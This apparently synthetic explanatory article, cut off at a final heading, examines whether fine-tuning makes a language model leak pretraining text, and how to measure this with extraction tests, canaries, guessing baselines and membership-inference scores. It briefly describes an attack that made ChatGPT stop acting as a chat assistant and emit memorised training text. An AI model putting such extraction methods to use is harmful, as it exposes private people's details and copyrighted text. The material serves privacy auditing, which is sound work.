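# Does fine-tuning a language model make it leak more of its pretraining data?

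## How language models retain training text and what fine-tuning changes

Large language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Many of these passages are harmless boilerplate, but some contain a private person's phone number or pages of a copyrighted novel. Hospitals, law firms and other organisations often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their own. Fine-tuning can make the model reproduce its original training text more often or less often.

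### Training by prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out the usual training objective, a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

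Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a training document, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.99 adds about 0.01. Training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, in small steps that lower the loss.

A model with the lowest possible loss would recite its training data. For years many researchers thought that large corpora ruled this out, because the average loss on training text was hardly lower than on new text. OpenAI's GPT-2 was trained on about 12 passes through 40 gigabytes of web text, and its training loss ended only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless collected 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2 and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. These extreme cases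 were too few to noticeably change the average. If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token, blind guessing produces the number once in ten billion tries, while a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 produces it about one time in three.

### From a web corpus to a hospital's model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web, called the pretraining corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more for handling long documents.

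Alignment training comes next and turns the base model into an aligned model, one that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer trains the model on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to set tasks. Alignment training is short compared with pretraining. For the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters (weights), the base stages took about 47 days and the later stages about 9.

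Suppose a hospital wants a model to condense a patient's clinical notes into a discharge summary. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and fine-tunes it on several thousand past sets of notes with their summaries. This example is realistic, since *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) describes adapting open-source models to clinical text for the same task, and Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models for diagnosis on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The hospital usually can't inspect the pretraining corpus, because most open-weight releases include the final model without its data. Olmo 3 is one of the few "fully open" exceptions.

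The hospital's fine-tuning usually reduces the same kind of loss as pretraining, but computes it only on the hospital's own summaries. Any effect on the pretraining text the model has stored is therefore unintended, and the hospital's ordinary measures of summary quality will not detect it.

The choice of tuning method decides how much of the model can move:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight.
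- Head-only tuning updates only the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities.
- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times, according to *LoRA* (2021).
- Prompt tuning, which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) covers alongside LoRA, leaves the model as it is and trains a small set of vectors that the software attaches to each input.

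### Memorised, extracted or guessed

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights hold that piece in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it in its output. Text can remain in the weights even if no known prompt brings it out, so a failed attempt at extraction does not prove that the text is gone.

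ChatGPT is the best-known example. In standard tests in 2023, the aligned model behind it appeared to have memorised almost nothing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, then found a way to make it stop replying like a chat assistant, and it produced large amounts of training text. Alignment training had changed how the model replied without removing the text it had memorised. Fine-tuning might also disrupt this trained behaviour, and Cooper, who is highly critical of some recent claims in this area, considers it well established that fine-tuning can make a model output text it memorised earlier.

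A language model can leak personal details without reproducing a passage of its training text. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested two ways of recovering email addresses from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, using 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from its training corpus. The first prompts the model with the words that precede the address in the training data. The second, which tests association, uses a prompt that an outsider writes, usually around the owner's name. Given the 200 preceding tokens, the largest model completed 8.8% of the addresses. Given a name and no hint of the email domain, it recovered 1.24% with the most successful prompt and close to zero with the others. Association is the more worrying ability, since someone who already has the surrounding text generally has the address as well.

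A model may also guess an address correctly without having memorized it. When Huang and colleagues supplied five examples from the same email domain, the largest model's accuracy rose to 37%, but a simple rule for building addresses from names scored 47%. They also tested the prompt that had succeeded 1.24% of the time on addresses absent from the corpus, where it succeeded 0.19% of the time. Training on the addresses can explain only the difference between those two rates.

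Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, made the same kind of check for whole passages. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters correctly completed about 40% of the passages in a test set drawn from its own corpus. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different web text, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. (Researchers now normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, around 37 words, to keep such coincidences out.)

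Researchers disagree about how much of the reported leakage of personal data is guessing. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt, dividing the length of the longest string they shared by the length of the address or number. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the prompt contained 90% of the email address on average when the model recovered it and 50% when it failed. Several "recovered" phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers kept only cases with little overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages they tested.

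That result is a reason to distrust a raw count of recovered addresses, but it does not show that models hold no personal details. The overlap filter also removes memorised addresses that are easy to guess, so it gives a lower bound on memorisation. A controlled experiment gives evidence that models can retain such details. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted made-up biographies into the pretraining data of some models and withheld them from otherwise identical ones, choosing at random which biographies to insert and how many times. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for someone who had the rest of it to infer a missing detail almost perfectly. Accuracy was much lower when they had only the name.

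### Which text a model memorises

In an early study, Carlini and colleagues (2022) found that memorisation rose steadily with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the corpus and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model completed. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The test set deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so the trends are more informative than the absolute rates.

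Later work has kept and refined these factors. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in the literature, and notes that larger models need fewer repetitions. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The same inserted texts were memorised less strongly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Timing also matters. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter produced more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run.

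The hospital's fine-tuned model can leak data from both its pretraining corpus and its fine-tuning set. The fine-tuning set is more exposed in almost every respect, because the model is trained on it last, it is tiny, and training often passes over it several times. The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the Yale records regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information. This is a serious leak of fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show whether web text from pretraining became easier to extract.

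As training continues, a model may forget some of its pretraining text, though not necessarily quickly. Li and colleagues also studied models that had gone through an extra round of pretraining on medical text, and found that up to 87% of what the models had memorised in that round remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks. This figure is a maximum, and it covers text from late in training, which the timing results of Wei and colleagues suggest models should retain best. They could retain less of the older web text.

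It takes care to tell whether a model memorised text during pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, a small model, to summarise news articles and ran its outputs through a plagiarism detector that also counts paraphrase. The detector flagged 22.3% of cases, but it had already flagged 14% before fine-tuning, possibly in part because some of the articles were also in the pretraining data. Testing only the fine-tuned model would have made fine-tuning appear responsible for the full 22.3%. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) still list how to attribute memorised text to pretraining or fine-tuning as an open question.

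### Whom a leak harms and who can reach the model

A leak from the hospital's notes harms its patients, while a leak from the pretraining corpus harms people who may never have heard of the hospital, including authors whose books were in the corpus and private individuals whose details were on the web. In the 2020 study, Carlini and colleagues extracted one person's name, address, email and phone number, which had appeared online as contact information for a software project. They regard this as a privacy violation, even though the details had been public, because the model repeats them outside the context for which the person shared them.

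The risk to each of these people depends on who can access the model and how. There are broadly three kinds of access. A user who can only prompt the model, such as a clinician at a ward terminal, sends text and reads the reply, and the operator can filter replies, keep logs and limit the length of prompts. A customer with a fine-tuning interface uploads examples and can then query the changed model, but doesn't hold the weights. Cooper mentions such interfaces from OpenAI and Google, and one called Tinker from Thinking Machines. Anyone who holds open weights can prompt the model, read its exact probabilities and retrain it, with no filter and no limit except their computing budget.

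The last two can train the model further before extracting text from it, so the relevant measure for them is recoverability, the amount of training data that someone can obtain after such training. A person who has the hospital's original open-weight model could fine-tune it without the hospital's help. If the hospital publishes its own version, that person benefits only if it yields more text than the original for the same effort.

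Any comparison therefore has to hold effort fixed, including the number of queries, the computing time and what the person knows beforehand. It also has to use the model that fine-tuning started from, so if the hospital began with an aligned model, the comparison should be with that model. Fine-tuning could produce a model that reproduces more web text than the aligned model but less than the original base model, so whether it appears to leak more would depend on which of the two it was compared with.

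Fine-tuning makes a model leak more of its pretraining data if a person with the same access and effort can obtain more pretraining records from the fine-tuned model than from the model before fine-tuning. Both counts cover the same fixed set of records and subtract the number that the person would have gotten by guessing.

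## Testing whether a model reproduces training text

In an extraction test, a tester takes a fixed set of passages from the pretraining corpus, tries to get a model to output each one, and counts the successes. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, the tester runs the test on the model before and after fine-tuning. The choice of "before" model, the prompts and the definition of success can each change whether fine-tuning appears to increase leakage.

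### Choosing the "before" model

Suppose a base model reproduces 90 of 100 passages, the aligned model built from it reproduces 10, and a fine-tuned version of the aligned model reproduces 50. The fine-tuned model leaks five times as many passages as the aligned model and 44% fewer than the base model. Since fine-tuning started from the aligned model, its effect is the rise from 10 to 50. The comparison with the base model matters if the hospital is deciding whether to publish its weights and the base model is already public, because an outsider can then get 90 passages from the base model.

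Nasr and colleagues generated 50 million tokens with the aligned model behind ChatGPT, and 0.02% of them belonged to long passages that also appear on the web. The figure was 0.85% for a presumably comparable OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. A customer whose fine-tuned version scored 0.2% could therefore report a tenfold rise compared with the aligned model or a fourfold fall compared with the other.

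Besides the passages and the number of attempts, the sampling settings and prompts must be the same in both runs. The prompt includes anything the hospital's software puts before the user's text, such as instructions or retrieved documents. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding documents. Using 50,000 web passages and three instruction-tuned models, they computed the probability of 32 tokens of each passage, first given only the preceding text and then with a related or an unrelated document in front. The largest group of extractable passages stayed extractable in every condition. Adding a document moved some others below the threshold for extraction and a smaller number above it. Almost all of the passages that switched were already close to the threshold, and switches became rarer as the model received more of the original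 passage. If a tester compares a bare aligned model with a fine-tuned one running inside the hospital's software, the comparison will therefore mix the effect of the documents with the effect of the training.

Using the same prompts for both models can still favour one of them, because an aligned model replies to a passage as if it were a user's message instead of continuing it. Fine-tuning may also change which prompt format works best for getting a model to continue text. One solution is to fix a list of prompt formats in advance, run all of them on both models with the same number of attempts, and count a passage as extracted from a model if any format gets the model to reproduce it.

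### Prompting with the start of a passage

The most common test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the suffix. In their 2022 study of GPT-Neo, Carlini and colleagues ran a version of this test on 100,000 random sequences from the Pile, the model's public training corpus. The sequences were 100 to 1,000 tokens long, and the model succeeded if it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Random sampling gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole corpus, which a test set weighted towards repeated passages cannot do.

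Most such tests use greedy decoding, which always outputs the model's most probable next token. The result is repeatable, but a single token can change it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia, a family of open models also trained on the Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the training text and the test recorded a failure. Ordinary sampling, which picks tokens in proportion to their probability, would have produced the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

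Greedy decoding can also overstate how often users see training text. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.87, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time. A user whose software samples from the model's probabilities gets it about once in a thousand attempts, because 0.87^50 is roughly 0.001.

### Counting attempts

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no outcome with a probability. Let p be the chance that one sample reproduces the suffix. All of n independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

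chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of reproducing the text, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Raising that chance to q takes at least log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) attempts, or about 3,000 for q = 95%. Repeated attempts are a realistic threat when the target is something like a card number, because an attacker can often check elsewhere whether it is genuine.

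A tester can calculate p without drawing thousands of samples by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 passages by drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the results agreed. The method requires the model's token probabilities, so a tester whose interface returns only text has to sample.

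Repeated sampling can reveal much more leakage than greedy decoding. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes under greedy decoding and up to 9.04% with enough sampling. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling, whatever the number of attempts. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning could also get the direction of change wrong if it relies on greedy decoding. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes both measures.

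The right number of samples, n, depends on who has access to the model. A hospital that limits each clinician to a few dozen queries can look at the rate for that n, but someone who holds the weights can draw as many samples as their budget allows. Fine-tuning might well raise the rate at small n and lower it at large n, by making a few passages almost certain to appear and many others less likely.

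An average over passages can also hide a severe leak. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. But when they tested individual books, moving the test window ten characters at a time, they found the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A tester should therefore keep the result for each passage and report how many passages became extractable after fine-tuning and how many stopped being extractable, as well as the net change.

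### Exact and near-verbatim matches

An exact-match test rejects a page of a novel if one comma is wrong. Near-verbatim scoring allows some differences, for example by setting a maximum number of edits or a minimum share of words in the same order. The probability of a near-verbatim match is harder to compute because so many slightly different outputs count, so testers usually generate text and score it. Allowing small differences can change the results considerably. Cooper and colleagues report that passages near their 0.1% threshold, which should take about a thousand attempts to reproduce exactly, often come out nearly verbatim in a single deterministic attempt.

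The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same web text and books. One was trained to predict text from left to right, and the other was also trained to fill in missing middles. The left-to-right model had 3,279 test passages above the threshold for exact extraction, compared with 2,230 for the fill-in model. But the fill-in model had slightly higher average overlap with the original text, at 0.198 compared with 0.190. It assigned moderate probability to more of the passages, while the left-to-right model assigned very high probability to a smaller number. For passages repeated 128 times in both models' training, the fill-in model also scored higher on short exact matches, but this lead disappeared as the required match grew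 longer.

These two models differed in pretraining, not fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also shifts probability between exact and approximate continuations. A model that reproduces fewer passages word for word may still reveal most of their content, so an audit needs to measure both exact and approximate reproduction.

### Generating freely and searching the corpus

Prefix tests measure what someone who already has part of a passage can extract. To find out what can be extracted without that help, Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with short random snippets of text, generated a billion tokens with each, and searched the training corpus for matches. They used a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the corpus, to search terabytes of text quickly. Depending on the model, 0.16% to 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens.

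That rate alone is a poor measure of leakage, since a model could reach it by repeating one software licence. The number of distinct passages is more informative, but it depends on how long the test runs. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct passages than GPT-Neo 6B, but then it began to repeat itself, and GPT-Neo overtook it in a much longer test. A short test of a fine-tuned model could mislead in the same way if fine-tuning has changed how varied the model's output is.

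Free generation and prefix prompting recover overlapping but different sets of text. Prefix prompting recovered 5,010 passages in a sample from GPT-Neo 6B's corpus. Free generation recovered 1,799 of those and another 618 that prefix prompting missed. The prefix test may have missed them because it used greedy decoding.

To test models whose training data is secret, Nasr and colleagues built a substitute index from four public corpora totaling nine terabytes. The index misses any training text outside those corpora, so it undercounts reproduced text. It can also distort a comparison between unrelated models, because one company's training data may resemble the public corpora more than another's. This is less of a problem when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because both share the same pretraining corpus. The tester must still set aside any match that also occurs in the fine-tuning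 data, since the model may have learned that passage during fine-tuning.

### Planted canaries

With natural text it is hard to know how likely a model would have been to produce a passage it had never seen. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, avoided the problem by planting canaries, random sequences that they added to the training data on purpose. One canary was a short sentence that ended in nine random digits. After training, they ranked the planted version against all the other versions they could have planted, from the most probable under the model to the least. The exposure of a canary is

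exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If there are a million candidates and the canary ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. A canary that the model never saw is equally likely to have any rank, so its median exposure is 1 bit. Fine-tuning that moved a canary from first place to thousandth would lower its exposure by about 10 bits, and someone guessing in order of probability would need a thousand guesses to find it instead of one. When there are too many candidates to rank, the tester can estimate exposure from a random sample.

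Exposure can detect memorisation that is too weak for extraction. Researchers planted a canary 10,000 times among the billions of word sequences used to train Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in emails. The canary's exposure reached only 10, and their extraction methods could not have recovered it. Even a canary that ranks first will not necessarily appear in ordinary use. For example, the nine-digit canary began with a 2, but the model rated 0 the most likely first digit, so choosing the most likely digit at each step would not have produced the canary.

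The measure has a maximum, so a canary that ranks first before and after fine-tuning gets the same score even if the model now assigns it a much higher probability. Carlini and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve to the candidates' probabilities, which gives an estimate that can exceed the maximum. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found in *Train Once, Answer All* that a model memorised canaries made of rare tokens more easily than those made of random tokens, so scores for different types of canary are not comparable.

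A hospital that downloads a finished model can't plant canaries in the pretraining data, because the developer has already trained on it. Canaries in the hospital's own notes would measure leakage of those notes, not of the pretraining data. The hospital could instead apply its fine-tuning recipe to an open model with known insertions. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues are suitable because the researchers published which texts they inserted, how often (up to 256 times), and which similar texts they left out. How far the result applies to the hospital's own model depends on how similar the two models are.

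### Ruling out coincidence

Nasr and colleagues arrived at the usual minimum match of 50 tokens by comparing news articles newer than the largest training corpora with the text in those corpora. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded low-information strings, such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers. Cooper regards this minimum as the field's standard and therefore objects to a study of fine-tuning and books that counted matches of five words instead of roughly 37 (about 50 tokens). Chance matches quickly become rarer with length, because each additional word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued.

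Even a long match can be a false positive. The prompt may contain or paraphrase the text that the model is supposed to remember, or the model may assemble the passage from variants of it. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment and trained a model that completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared in its training data in that exact form. A long match is strong evidence that the model learned the content somewhere, but weaker evidence that a particular document was in the corpus.

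A negative control measures false positives by running the same test on text that the model can't have memorised. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on four books from 2025, which the Llama 3.1 models could not have seen because their training data ended in July 2024. In one of these novels, no 50-token suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. The threshold for extraction was one in a thousand.

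They also tested older books on Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The model still reproduced four short passages from one of them, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. It had probably learned these from other sources. Cooper considers changing the model a weaker control than using new text. Quotations like these are one reason to inspect any matches by hand.

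The control needs the same number of attempts as the main test. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with spam emails that Pythia had never seen. When a 10% chance of reproducing an email within the allowed attempts was enough to count it as extracted, the rate for the unseen emails was effectively zero up to 50,000 attempts. With more attempts, some unseen emails counted as extracted, but their rate stayed below 1% while the Enron rate passed 5%.

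The control also has to be run on both the original and the fine-tuned model. Training on discharge summaries makes a model better at predicting medical phrases, so after fine-tuning it may complete more medical web pages, including pages it has never seen. The increase on seen pages can count as additional leakage only to the extent that it exceeds the increase on unseen pages.

Unseen text may differ from training text in other ways, for example by being newer or covering different subjects. A matched checkpoint is a copy of the model trained in the same way except that it never saw the target data. Testing both models on the same text avoids the problem. The Hubble models come in such pairs, and the texts inserted into their training data were chosen at random, so seen and unseen texts also differ only by chance. Bordt and Pawelczyk made a pair with less compute by retraining one of the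 Allen Institute's open models, OLMo-2-1B, with ten sets of experimental changes at once and using the original for comparison. Their version stopped at 210 billion tokens, earlier than the original, so the match is close but imperfect.

To study fine-tuning, a researcher fine-tunes both the exposed and the unexposed model on the same data. If only the exposed model then produces a target text, the text must have come from pretraining. If both produce it, the exposed model could have got it from the fine-tuning data or the prompt, or guessed it. Researchers have used such pairs of checkpoints to test whether fine-tuning brings back personal details. An organisation with a downloaded model can rarely afford to pretrain a second one, so it will usually have to rely on unseen text instead.

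### When the test finds nothing

A failed extraction gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. ChatGPT's extraction rate was initially 0.02%, below that of OPT 1.3B, the next lowest in the comparison. Prompts that stopped it from replying like a chat assistant raised the rate about 150-fold, to roughly three times that of the comparable model that continues text.

A test can miss memorized information because of the direction of its questions. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between users with invented personalities into the training data of their Hubble models. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models did little better than chance at picking the right personality. But given a personality and ten usernames, the largest model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. Some measures are also more sensitive than others. One model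 assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that had appeared four times in training than to passages it had never seen, but it recited passages only once they had appeared 16 times.

In a before-and-after comparison, both counts of reproduced training text are lower bounds, so the difference between them is not a lower bound on the change. If a tester spends a week finding prompts that work on the fine-tuned model and then tries the same prompts on the original, a large increase may mostly reflect the extra searching. A fair comparison requires an equally long search for prompts that work on the original model. An apparent decrease can also mislead, because the fine-tuned model may have stopped reproducing text only for the prompts that worked before.

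### Subtracting what can be guessed about a person

A phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens, so the length rule can't distinguish memorization from guessing for personal details like this. But such details are central to the debate about fine-tuning. *The Janus Interface* (2023), which studied fine-tuning as a way to recover personal data from earlier training, defines leakage as recovering associations between people and their details. A test based on long passages would miss these associations.

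Association tests usually have low success rates, so lucky guesses can noticeably change the results. When Luo and colleagues gave their largest model people's names, sometimes with another detail, it returned the correct email address in 0.06% of cases and the correct phone number in less than 0.01%.

The remedy is to repeat the questions for people whose details were not in the corpus, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-Neo. The two groups should have a similar mix of languages, email providers and common and rare names. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

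| Correct email addresses | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| People in the corpus | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| People not in the corpus | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Difference | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |

The raw success rate for people in the corpus nearly tripled, but most of that increase came from better guessing, which fine-tuning on staff emails could easily produce. The part that memorization of the corpus can explain rose by half a percentage point. With 1,000 people in each group, that is five addresses, too few to distinguish from chance.

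The number of correct guesses to subtract depends on the detail being tested. In the biographies that Wei and colleagues wrote for Hubble, the names fit the nationalities, so a model can often guess a nationality from a name without having seen the biography. The same biographies contain long random identifiers, which are practically impossible to guess, so a single correct one is strong evidence of memorisation. If the test offers ten possible answers, random guessing gets 10% right on average, and a model can do better by guessing if some of the answers are implausible.

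When no comparable group of unseen people is available, the overlap measure of Luo and colleagues can partly substitute for one, because it discards addresses that the prompt largely spells out. It works for email addresses and phone numbers but not for details such as nationality or religion. A name can strongly suggest a person's nationality without sharing any letters with it, so a correct guess would pass the filter and be counted as memorized.

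## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Extraction tests miss text that a model has stored too weakly to reproduce, but membership inference can detect fainter traces. Someone who already has a record, such as an email or a web page, looks at how the model responds to it and guesses whether it was in the training data. A correct guess reveals no new text from the record, but it can still do harm. If a model's training set contained only the notes of an addiction clinic, knowing that someone's notes were in it would reveal that the person was a patient. A tester can also use membership inference to check whether fine-tuning strengthens or weakens the traces of pretraining text.

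### A choice between two hypotheses

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, describe the test as a game with two coin flips. One coin decides whether a record x goes into the pretraining corpus, and the other decides whether it goes into the fine-tuning data. A challenger trains the model accordingly, and an attacker guesses how the coins fell. To study what fine-tuning does to pretraining data, they keep x out of the fine-tuning data and give the attacker the model from both before and after fine-tuning. The attacker then chooses between two hypotheses:

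- Null hypothesis: x was in neither dataset.
- Alternative hypothesis: x was in the pretraining corpus but not in the fine-tuning data.

The attacker computes a membership score from the model's outputs and concludes that the record was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the attacker wrongly flags fewer records but misses more that were in the training data.

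### From raw loss to likelihood ratios

The simplest score is the model's average loss per token on the record. Training lowers the loss on training text, so a low loss suggests membership. But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, such as a standard legal disclaimer, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even if it was in the corpus. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the raw loss with four scores that try to correct for this:

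- The reference score is loss(x; target model) − loss(x; reference model). If a text is easy for both models, the difference is close to zero.
- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. This allows for repetitive text, which is easy to predict and compresses well.
- The neighbourhood score subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text.
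- Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely k% of the tokens.

Min-K% assumes that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens to which the model gives low probability. Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight tokens with probability 0.9 and a rare surname that takes up the other two. A model trained on the sentence gives each surname token a probability of 0.05, and a model not trained on it gives each 0.005. The average loss over the sentence is 0.68 for the first model and 1.14 for the second. With k set to 20%, Min-K% averages the loss over only the two surname tokens, which gives 3.0 and 5.3.

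None of these scores shows what the loss on this particular record would have been if the model had never trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates this directly. The attacker trains many reference models, also called shadow models, in the same way as the target, some with x in their training data and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, give the score as

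Λ(x) = p_IN(f(x)) / p_OUT(f(x))

Here f(x) is the target model's loss on x, p_IN is the distribution of losses on x among the reference models trained on it, and p_OUT is the distribution among those that were not. The attacker usually fits a normal curve to each group of losses and evaluates both curves at f(x). Their ratio, Λ, is 1 when the loss gives no evidence either way. Suppose the losses average 2.2 for models trained on x and 2.5 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target's loss is 2.3. That loss is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second, so Λ is about 4.5. A loss of 2.3 is therefore about 4.5 times as likely if x was in the training data.

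*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that LiRA is widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability, and that the amount of retraining required is the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine audits. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack, and doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%. However, few organisations can pretrain even one large model for a test.

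### Why averages mislead

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like average accuracy, the AUC combines results from records that differ greatly in how exposed they are.

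Two attacks with the same accuracy can differ in how reliably they identify individual members. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack that classifies 55% of each group correctly is barely better than a coin flip for any record. An attack that correctly identifies 10% of the members and labels everything else a non-member is also 55% accurate, but every record it flags was in the training data. For this reason, researchers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack finds when it may mislabel only, say, 0.1% or 1% of non-members as members.

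Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false accusations if members are rare. Take 1,000 members among 1,000,000 candidates and a test that finds 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 50 members. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 non-members, which is 999 people or documents. Only 50 of the 1,049 accusations are right, or 4.8%. If half of the candidates were members, the same test would be right 98% of the time. In general,

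share of accusations that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of members among the candidates, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Most published evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, which is far more favourable than searching the web for pages in a pretraining corpus.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the small sets of records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates were not very reproducible from one run to the next, although its ranking of records by vulnerability remained informative. An auditor can therefore use the scores to choose which records to examine, but a single run is a poor basis for naming particular ones.

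### Why most pretraining records are hard to detect

Duan and colleagues tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using training passages from the Pile as members and passages from its held-out test set as non-members. None of the five scores exceeded an AUC of 0.6 for any model on any source except GitHub code. For the largest model on Wikipedia text, the AUC was 0.516 for the raw loss and 0.579 for the reference score.

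They give two main explanations. The first is that a pretraining corpus is huge and the model usually trains on each document about once, so one document has little effect on the weights. The attacks became more successful with each additional pass over the same data. The second is that members and non-members share a lot of text. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared somewhere in the Pile, and for GitHub code the figure was 77%. A model can assign a high probability to a document it never trained on because most of the document's phrases appeared elsewhere in its training data.

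The overlap also makes it unclear what should count as membership. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training passage with a random one, the tests usually classified the altered passage as a non-member, even though almost all of the original remained. Paraphrases were mostly classified the same way. A negative membership test therefore does not show that the model hasn't learned the information in a passage, which is what matters to someone worried that it has learned the date of a secret product launch.

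### False successes

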